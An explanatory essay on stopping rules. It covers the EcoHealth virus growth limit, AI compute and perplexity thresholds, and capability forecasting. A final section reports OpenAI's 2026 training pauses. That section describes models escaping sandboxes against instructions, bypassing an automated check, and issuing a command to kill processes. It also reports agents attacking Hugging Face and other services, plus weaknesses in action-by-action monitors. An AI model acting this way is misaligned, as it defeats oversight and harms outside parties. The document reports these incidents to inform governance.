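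## A stopping rule for virus experiments

When virologists combine parts of different coronaviruses, nobody can calculate beforehand how well the new virus will grow. They also have no equivalent of the graph that lets physicists see criticality approaching as they load a reactor. In 2016 the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, addressed this problem by writing a limit into a grant.

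The grant, worth about $3.7 million, went to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. EcoHealth paid part of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where scientists made chimeras, viruses that combine parts of more than one natural virus. If a chimera grew more than one log better than natural strains, EcoHealth had to stop and report it. One log means ten times as much virus, and two logs means a hundred times as much.

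The origin of COVID-19 is a separate question. NIH has said it does not believe the disputed experiments were associated with the virus that causes the disease.

### A forecast, then a measurement

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the respiratory route. Applying this test requires predicting a project's results. The main account of how NIH applied it to EcoHealth is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department.

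On 28 May 2016, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that ran the grant, told EcoHealth that its work might fall under the pause. In a letter made public through a records request, they asked EcoHealth to make the forecast itself, giving it 15 days to state whether it reasonably anticipated that each chimera would be more harmful or transmissible than the natural MERS virus (NIAID, 2022).

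EcoHealth replied that the work was highly unlikely to produce anything harmful, but offered a safeguard in case it did. If a chimera grew better than a set benchmark, or grew more efficiently in human airway cells, EcoHealth would stop all experiments with it, inform NIAID and help decide what to do next. In July NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply and made EcoHealth's proposed growth benchmark a condition of the grant.

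NIH (2021) later told Congress that the work did not need HHS review because these bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans. It had added the growth condition "out of an abundance of caution". NIH used a forecast to decide whether the work could start, and required the measurement in case the forecast was wrong.

This arrangement is sensible because people can accept it without agreeing on how likely a chimera is to be dangerous. A scientist who thinks a chimera is almost certainly harmless gives up little by promising to stop if it grows ten times better, and an official who is less sure gets some protection without having to prove the scientist wrong.

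The reasons for choosing ten were mostly practical. Reviewers had already used a tenfold increase as a criterion for taking a second look at research. A scientist quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, said smaller differences are hard to measure with confidence. Neither reason shows that danger begins at a tenfold increase, and no theory connects that much extra growth with a virus's ability to cause a pandemic. A virus might also make animals sicker without growing much better.

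The rule also gave no early warning, because a virus had to exist before anyone could find that it was over the limit. The rule could only restrict what scientists did with the virus next, so the laboratory's containment had to be good enough for a virus that exceeded the limit.

After a breach, reviewers would consider whether to reassess the aims of the research or add new biosafety measures. NIAID revised the condition in June 2018. The auditors write that the new version required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately of growth more than one log above natural strains, and that further work might need a review by HHS. They do not mention a requirement to stop work.

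### A result over the line

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due by the end of September 2019. EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021, 11 days after NIH asked for it. NIH staff concluded from the report that a chimera had grown more than one log better than natural strains and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately.

EcoHealth's reply, which the HHS Office of Inspector General printed with the audit, disputed this on several grounds:

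- **The measure.** Virologists normally use "growth" to mean the amount of infectious virus. The experiment had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which can also come from dead or incomplete virus.
- **The timing.** The chimeras were ahead only in the earliest part of the experiment. By the end there was no discernible difference.
- **The sample.** The scientists had used few mice and had not repeated the experiment.

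The first argument has some force. NIAID's wording, "enhanced growth by more than 1 log compared to wild type strains", doesn't specify what to count, when to count it, or which natural strain to use for the comparison, and a chimera has more than one natural parent. Critics had found a similar gap in the research proposal. In a *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), then the acting head of NIH, they complained that EcoHealth had not specified how it would evaluate the viruses' ability to cause disease.

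But if infectious virus was the right thing to measure, EcoHealth could not have known whether the chimeras were within the limit, because nobody had measured infectious virus. Unless the genetic count was good enough to apply the rule, the rule was not in operation.

The other two arguments are about what the result meant, which the second review was supposed to judge. A tenfold difference among a few mice could well be due to chance. EcoHealth could have reported the result with that explanation and let the reviewers decide whether they agreed.

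EcoHealth also said that it had already reported the same experiment. It had emailed its fourth-year report to NIH in April 2018 and discussed it by phone that July, and NIH staff had raised no concern. NIH could not tell from the two reports whether they described the same experiment.

The original laboratory notebooks might have settled this. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and followed up two months later (NIH, 2022). EcoHealth passed the request to the Wuhan institute, which had not supplied the notebooks by the time the audit came out. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop funding the institute 18 months before asking for the notebooks, and that political tension had since cut off communication between the scientists.

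If EcoHealth is right about the date, neither EcoHealth nor NIH looks better. The experiment would have taken place under the 2016 condition, which required EcoHealth to stop as well as report, and NIH would have had the result for more than three years before objecting.

### What the inspector general found

The auditors examined how EcoHealth and NIH had monitored the work and concluded that NIH had "missed opportunities to more effectively monitor research". The auditors did not decide whether the virus had crossed the threshold.

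EcoHealth said the report was late because NIH's online system had locked it out after NIH renewed the grant in July 2019. The auditors confirmed that someone had started the report that month, but found no evidence that EcoHealth had told NIH about any trouble with access. The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) also found that the evidence did not support EcoHealth's claim. NIH was at fault too, because HHS policy required it to follow up on a missing report within 30 days and it took nearly two years.

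The two sides also disagreed about the word "immediately". EcoHealth argued that its award notice had not used the phrase "immediately notify" and had set no timeframe. The auditors replied that the June 2018 notice did require immediate notification, and that an annual report did not meet that requirement. That seems right, because the fifth year of the grant began on 1 June 2018, and a result from its first week could have gone unreported for almost 16 months and still appeared in an on-time report. However, the auditors found no evidence that NIH had ever clearly defined the process or the deadline. They recommended that it do so, and NIH promised a definition within 90 days.

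The rule also had to work through a chain of three organisations. Under federal grant rules, NIH monitored EcoHealth, and EcoHealth monitored the Wuhan institute. EcoHealth staff met the institute's staff in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019. But the researchers who made a chimera were the first to know that it might be over the limit. EcoHealth learned of the results when the laboratory sent them, and NIH learned of them when EcoHealth reported them.

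Penalties followed much later. In August 2022 NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant because it thought no extra conditions could remedy the institute's breaches (NIH, 2022). It also required EcoHealth to inspect its other partners' facilities every six months. HHS barred the institute from federal funding in September 2023 and suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 (HHS, 2024). It barred EcoHealth in January 2025. Such penalties may deter other grantees, but they came too late to affect what anyone did with the chimera.

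### Federal policy since 2024

The "reasonably anticipated" test remained in use after the 2014 pause ended. From December 2017, HHS reviewed proposals if scientists could reasonably anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. A broader 2024 government policy kept the test and required researchers to reassess their work as results came in.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

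*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a new policy that covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens. The policy sets out seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. It bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that could lead to such an outcome needs a favourable review by an independent body.

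Researchers still have to forecast. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it is possible though highly unlikely. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in almost the same words. EcoHealth also described the danger as "highly unlikely" in 2016, and a researcher who gave the same answer today could still avoid the outside review. The main new check is that the independent body may audit up to a quarter of such answers each year.

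The word "achieves" is the more important change for experiments with unknown outcomes, because a project that everybody expected to be safe can become prohibited through its result. The duties that follow are much clearer than EcoHealth's were:

| Rule | Trigger | What the researcher must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID's condition, 2016 | Growth above the benchmark | Stop experiments with the virus and send NIAID the data | "Immediately", undefined |
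| NIAID's condition, 2018 | Growth more than one log above natural strains | Notify NIAID | "Immediately", undefined |
| Federal policy, 2026 | Research that may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function | Halt, and notify the funder and two contacts at the institution | Halt at once, notify within 24 hours |

The 2026 policy does not specify how much more transmissible an agent must become, or how to measure the change. A general definition can cover an agent that no list would have included, but a researcher who gets a surprising result must judge whether it is bad enough to end the project. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. That penalty might encourage prompt reports, or it might encourage people not to measure things they would have to report.

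Some infectious disease experts object to the policy itself because they fear it will stop carefully regulated research and leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review system.

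### What a trigger needs

EcoHealth and NIAID could have avoided much of their dispute by agreeing in 2016 on what to count, when to count it and which natural strain to compare against. AI developers who set capability thresholds also have to choose a measure. If two measures are reasonable, the parties can use both and act on whichever crosses the limit first, as the reactor students at Dresden do with their two detectors.

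Someone other than the experimenter also has to see the data. Under the 2026 policy, an institution whose work might become dangerous must have a review committee of at least five people without conflicts of interest. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year, but between checks it depends on the researcher to report a problem. A funder could require the laboratory to send the committee its growth measurements after every experiment, whether or not they were over the limit. The researcher would then not have to decide which results to report, and the committee would have a copy of the data if there were a later dispute.

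The 24-hour deadline applies only to the researcher, and the funder needs one too. When NIH did not ask for the fifth-year report, EcoHealth's staff took this to mean that they were complying. NIAID could have prevented this with a hold point, under which nobody could use a new chimera in another experiment until NIAID had confirmed in writing that it had seen the growth data. EcoHealth's own research would then have had to wait if its report was late or NIAID did not reply.

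## Grading an AI training run before it starts

The growth limit in the EcoHealth grant applied only once scientists had made a virus and measured it. A developer planning an AI training run has to choose security, staffing and tests before there is a model to measure. Analysts at a nuclear facility can start from its inventory of radioactive material, which they know in advance and which limits how much an accident could release. An AI equivalent would have to be known before training and put an upper bound on the possible harm.

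### Counting operations

The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A developer can estimate it from the hardware it books. Suppose a company reserves 20,000 chips for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run uses about 40 per cent of that speed:

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6 \times 10^{25}$$

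This run would fall between two legal thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026). The developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce "systemic", or large-scale, risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies above 10²⁶ operations.

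According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the compute total includes the main run and everything else meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating artificial training data. Developers should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reason for this rule, which is that developers allocate compute at the start and so can know early whether they will cross the threshold.

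*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is the most suitable measure proposed for identifying models that need scrutiny, because it correlates with ability and outsiders can verify it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares compute with uranium enrichment as a signal of nuclear risk, partly because few companies make the chips, but notes that developers do not always track exactly how much they use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute to model tests as the main threshold because tests cannot cover every risk.

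### Why compute is a weak proxy

Developers know the compute early, but it does not limit what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have placed the less capable model higher.

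The compute needed for a given ability also falls each year as developers find more efficient methods, whereas the amount of plutonium that would harm somebody 30 metres away stays the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises, identified four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold:

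- fine-tune a smaller model
- reuse parts of existing models
- expand an existing model
- use much more compute when the model runs.

The last is probably the hardest for regulators to deal with, because it happens after training. A model can write out long chains of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. None of the legal thresholds it reviews triggers a duty based on compute used after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used. One remedy it considers is a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to use this extra compute.

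The EU threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. The Commission can raise the number, but that would exempt the smaller, more efficient models that critics of thresholds worry about. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged that models at 10²⁵ might already have dangerous capabilities, and that a limit of 10²⁴ would be the most cautious but might create unnecessary burdens.

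Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls compute an imperfect proxy and recommends it only as an initial filter, much like the first screening of a nuclear building. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. That is better than the nuclear rules, which give no final categorisation to a building screened out at the start, but it depends on someone noticing the model.

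### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

Compute does predict one thing well, which is a model's average error at predicting text. A language model works through text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability $p_i$, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

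A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that loss falls smoothly as training grows, and researchers call such patterns scaling laws. In simplified form,

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + aC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is compute, $L_{\infty}$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to small runs. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 per cent of the loss that training can still remove. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of a large run from several small ones.

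The abilities that matter for safety are hard to predict from the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it.

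Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row and earns no credit for nine. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
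|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy rises by 30 points between the first two rows, but success rises by only 11. Between the last two rows, accuracy rises by 15 points and success by 49. Somebody who looks only at completed tasks would therefore see a sudden ability where marking each step shows steady progress.

This is a good reply to the claim that abilities appear from nowhere, but it is less reassuring about danger. Harm usually depends on completing the whole task. An attacker who gets nine of ten steps right, for example, has not broken into the computer. A forecaster would have to know which steps the dangerous task needs and measure each one, before anyone has seen a model complete the task.

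Even then the forecast would be rough. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.90 per step and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.87 to 0.93, the chance of completing a ten-step task is between 25 and 48 per cent. For a 50-step task it is between 0.1 and 2.7 per cent, a 28-fold range.

The model may also get more than one try at each step. If it notices each mistake and can retry once, its accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and its chance of getting ten steps right rises from 11 to 66 per cent, with no change in training. A developer who forecast the model's accuracy correctly but did not know that users would let it retry would underestimate its chance of success sixfold.

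A smooth average can also hide a specific ability when that ability affects very few tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 in the test text depends on a specialised skill, and a model that acquires the skill cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to nearly zero. Its average loss falls by about 0.00005, which is too small to see on a graph that runs from 1.0 to 0.7.

### How well forecasts have done

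In 2025 and 2026, forecasts of general ability were more accurate than forecasts of particular skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests into a single score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, gives a trend of about 15 points a year. At that rate, the best model would have scored about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month, scored 167.

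The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models were well above the trend on its cyber tasks. OpenAI later gave Astra its highest cyber risk rating, although the model's general score was within a point of the trend. A developer who had graded the run on general ability would have had little warning of the cyber risk.

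*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers a more cautious way to forecast, which is to estimate the score that only the best models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute, instead of the typical score. This upper limit is a little like the maximum credible yield in the Los Alamos memo, since it estimates how good a model could turn out to be. For most tasks it follows a smooth S-shaped curve as compute grows, and the curve has been stable over time. Mathematical reasoning was an exception, because better methods kept raising what models could do with the same compute. The curves also don't cover abilities that no test measures, and a run larger than any before it lies beyond the data.

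*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined when abilities appear during a training run. It compared models from Pythia, a family of small public models with many intermediate versions, or checkpoints, saved during training. Some of the models were the same size and differed only in their random starting point. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, they acquired the ability at different times, and at smaller sizes some never did. Larger models learned earlier on average. The study counted an ability as present only when the model's top answer was right. Such a strict measure can make a change look more sudden than it is, but it does not easily explain why one model learned a task that another, differing only in its starting point, never did.

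*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is more optimistic. It tracked when five sets of Pythia models learned to copy a repeated pattern. A component that looks back at the previous token strengthened a full checkpoint stage before the copying ability appeared. Physicists get a similar early signal from neutron counts as an assembly approaches criticality. All five sets, which shared some training settings, gained the ability after about 2.1 billion tokens.

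The method has limits for grading a large run. The models were tiny by current standards, and researchers already understood the mechanism behind copying, so they knew which component to watch. They do not seem to have anything comparable to watch for the skill of breaking into computers. Success was also hard to define. The researchers first defined the ability's arrival as the point when a model reached half its maximum score, but one late outlier distorted that measure, so they switched to fixed values. EcoHealth and NIAID had a similar problem with "growth", and found it only when they were already in dispute.

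Other forecasts are narrower. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes forecasts of whether a model will memorise a particular passage, based on smaller models or on early checkpoints of the same run. It also reports a method that uses signals from training to predict reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The method scored 0.82, which means that, given one case that later shows reward hacking and one that does not, it would rank them correctly 82 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The method is accurate enough to help decide which cases to check first, but not to justify leaving any unchecked.

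### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different quantity for the industry to measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Its logarithm is the loss in the scaling laws, so lower is better. The company published its own figures, measured on its internal code:

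| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability for the right token | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but expected to be "transformative" |

The percentages assume natural logarithms and are geometric averages, which give extra weight to bad misses.

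Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a set perplexity until they can understand and monitor models well enough. For example, they might first need a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He did not specify the first limit or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI backed using perplexity alongside other evaluations and proposed that the conditions for passing the first limit focus on how well people can monitor the model.

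Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient method as well as when it buys more chips. It also stays useful after models have mastered the older tests. Scaling laws predict loss, so a developer could estimate the perplexity of a planned run, at least if its methods did not change much.

The proposal does not depend on knowing what will happen at any given value. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, includes a remark by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. So 0.70 would be a limit like the tenfold growth in the virus grant. No theory connects it to danger, but it would have some appeal to developers who disagree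 about what they would find there.

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same perplexity because nearly all of the improvement came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. A company that had reached the limit could hold its perplexity at 0.71 and put all its effort into reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model according to how it scores on tasks. The company might then improve its models a great deal without breaking the agreement.

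Comparing models from different companies is also hard, because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested one of its models on OpenAI's test set and reported a score of 0.819. It could compare the two companies' models directly because both companies divide text in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that other companies might need a measure per byte of text and different test data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

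OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Near that floor, a small improvement in perplexity could reflect a large gain in ability. Limits set at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability, whereas physicists add fewer fuel rods at a time as they approach criticality.

### Grading by forecast

People who think forecasts are good enough to grade by can cite the Capabilities Index. A grade also has to come early to be of much use, since a company may need months to improve its security. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, already agree to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain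 their assumptions.

The estimates are useful for planning, but it would be unwise to excuse a run from scrutiny because of them. The UK results suggest that a forecast can be right in general but too low for cyber skills, and underestimating is the more dangerous error. Forecasters could add a margin, for example by preparing for the ability they would expect from ten times the planned compute. Nobody knows whether ten times is enough, because there is no calculation of a maximum credible yield for cyber skills.

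### Testing again at checkpoints

Developers can also treat the first grade as provisional and test the model as it trains. Under the Code, they choose trigger points at which they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which may be automated. A trigger can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, the compute it uses when running, or its affordances (roughly, the tools and systems it can act on). Depending on the results, developers test more widely or do a full risk assessment. Whatever the results, they must do a full assessment before they put the model on the market.

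Some companies had already chosen how often to test. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first draft framework called for testing models fine-tuned for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computation. Anthropic's policy, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarised it, required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. If effective compute grows a hundredfold, the OpenAI rule requires six tests along the way and Anthropic's compute threshold requires three.

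Either spacing is a guess because developers have no equivalent of 1/M. Finding no dangerous ability at one checkpoint does not tell them how close the model is to acquiring one. Abilities can also fade, so a test result applies only to the version tested. The smallest Pythia model, for example, learned to copy patterns well and later lost much of that skill.

Tests can also miss capabilities that a model has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem how far developers can rely on capability tests for decisions about risk, and finds no consensus on how to keep such tests valid as models change. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make a good result harder to trust.

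Trigger points are weaker than the hold points that laboratories use, because the measure that creates them does not require training to wait for the test results. Coverage is also thinner for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around oversight. Even so, repeated testing is clearly better than a single forecast, because it replaces part of the forecast with measurements while there is still time to act.

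### Grading by what the model can reach

A developer could instead grade a run by the model's access, regardless of its ability. Before the run starts, staff can list whether the model will be able to use the internet, run code, read passwords or change the company's own systems. Its access also limits the harm it can do for as long as the barriers hold, since even a very skilled model can do little from a sealed computer system with no network. The chemist with the porous powder did something similar when she limited the gas going into the tube.

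A grade based on the model's tools and access, as well as its ability, would differ between stages of one project. A model in pre-training only predicts text, so it usually has no tools. In reinforcement learning it may run programs and operate a computer for hours, and the grade should rise even if the run uses much less compute. A model of modest ability with a network connection and somebody's passwords could reasonably get more scrutiny than a stronger model without them.

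eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing. The incident is a good reason to consider access when grading a run, but it also shows the weakness of grading by access alone. The barrier that limits a model's access is itself software, so whether it holds depends partly on how good the model is at breaking software.

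The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff wanted contractors to count sealed radioactive sources as part of the hazard until somebody had shown that the seals would survive an accident. By the same rule, a developer would grade a run as if the model could reach the internet until somebody had tried hard to get out of the isolated system and failed. The model's access during training is also a poor guide to what happens after a theft or after release, when users decide what to connect it to.

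Somebody still has to work out how a model could cause harm with the access it has. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies did not describe any structured way of doing this in detail, and tried a method from safety-critical engineering. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks for accidents that come from faulty control as well as from broken parts. Analysts follow four steps:

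1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they get.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause that to happen.

The third step uses four standard questions, which makes it a more specific prompt than "what if". Applied to an order to pause a training run, they might give these answers:

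| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The test misses the ability, so nobody orders a pause |
| Taking it causes a hazard | The pause also shuts off the monitoring of copies that are still running |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Another team has already copied the checkpoint and given it network access |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Training restarts before the new safeguards work |

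None of these answers requires a forecast of how capable the model will be. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of accidents that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of capability thresholds, model tests and emergency procedures. He also expects language models to do a growing share of the analysis, which would save experts' time but would need care if the model doing the analysis resembled the one under review.

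## How OpenAI paused and re-planned training in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI halted parts of its research several times, usually because a model had done something that OpenAI's tests and barriers were not designed to handle. Some pauses overlapped, and counts differ. The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* calls September's pause the second in three months, a count that omits the narrower ones.

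| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early July | Unwanted actions by a long-running model | Employees' access to that model | Limited access with new monitoring |
| July | The attack on Hugging Face | Models in research clusters that could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | One workload at a time |
| From 7 August | Signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | As each workload met the rules |
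| August | The attack and the Astra finding | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| Until 28 August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | After smaller runs and tests |
| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | On 1 October, without internet access |

### A model that kept trying

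The first pause involved a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when employees began using it.

In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat system, but the contest's rules required entrants to post on the public site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries credited it.

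Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they met a barrier. The sandbox had therefore looked stronger than it was.

In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated check blocked it, it found a way around the check. It said openly that it was doing this, both in its messages to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. Laboratory assessors describe scope creep similarly.

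OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it.

Before restoring limited access, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. The company did not publish the numbers, and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out and did nothing. If OpenAI rated it low for that reason, the rating reflected luck more than the harm the command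 could have done.

### The July attack

When OpenAI published that account on 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. By then, agents in its research clusters had attacked another company. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

In May and June, OpenAI started reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents found ways to get both. One of those models later drove a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents also hacked four other services.

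OpenAI ran the models without their usual safety guardrails because it expected them to stay inside the sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In its incident report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable control but did not apply it to the research that needed it.

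*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes OpenAI's response. Immediately after the incident, the company paused inference (running a model) for research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

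A laboratory responds in much the same way when it finds a fault in the assumptions behind many work documents. It stops the affected work, adds a common control, and then re-examines each job. Reviewing jobs separately is slow, but a single decision to restart everything would have relied on every job having the same weaknesses.

### Astra's cyber rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into levels, of which Critical is the highest. It requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High level, and also during development for those that reach Critical, whether or not the company plans to release them.

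On 7 August OpenAI determined, from preliminary evidence, that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyber risk. It paused internal Astra work until that work met stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.)

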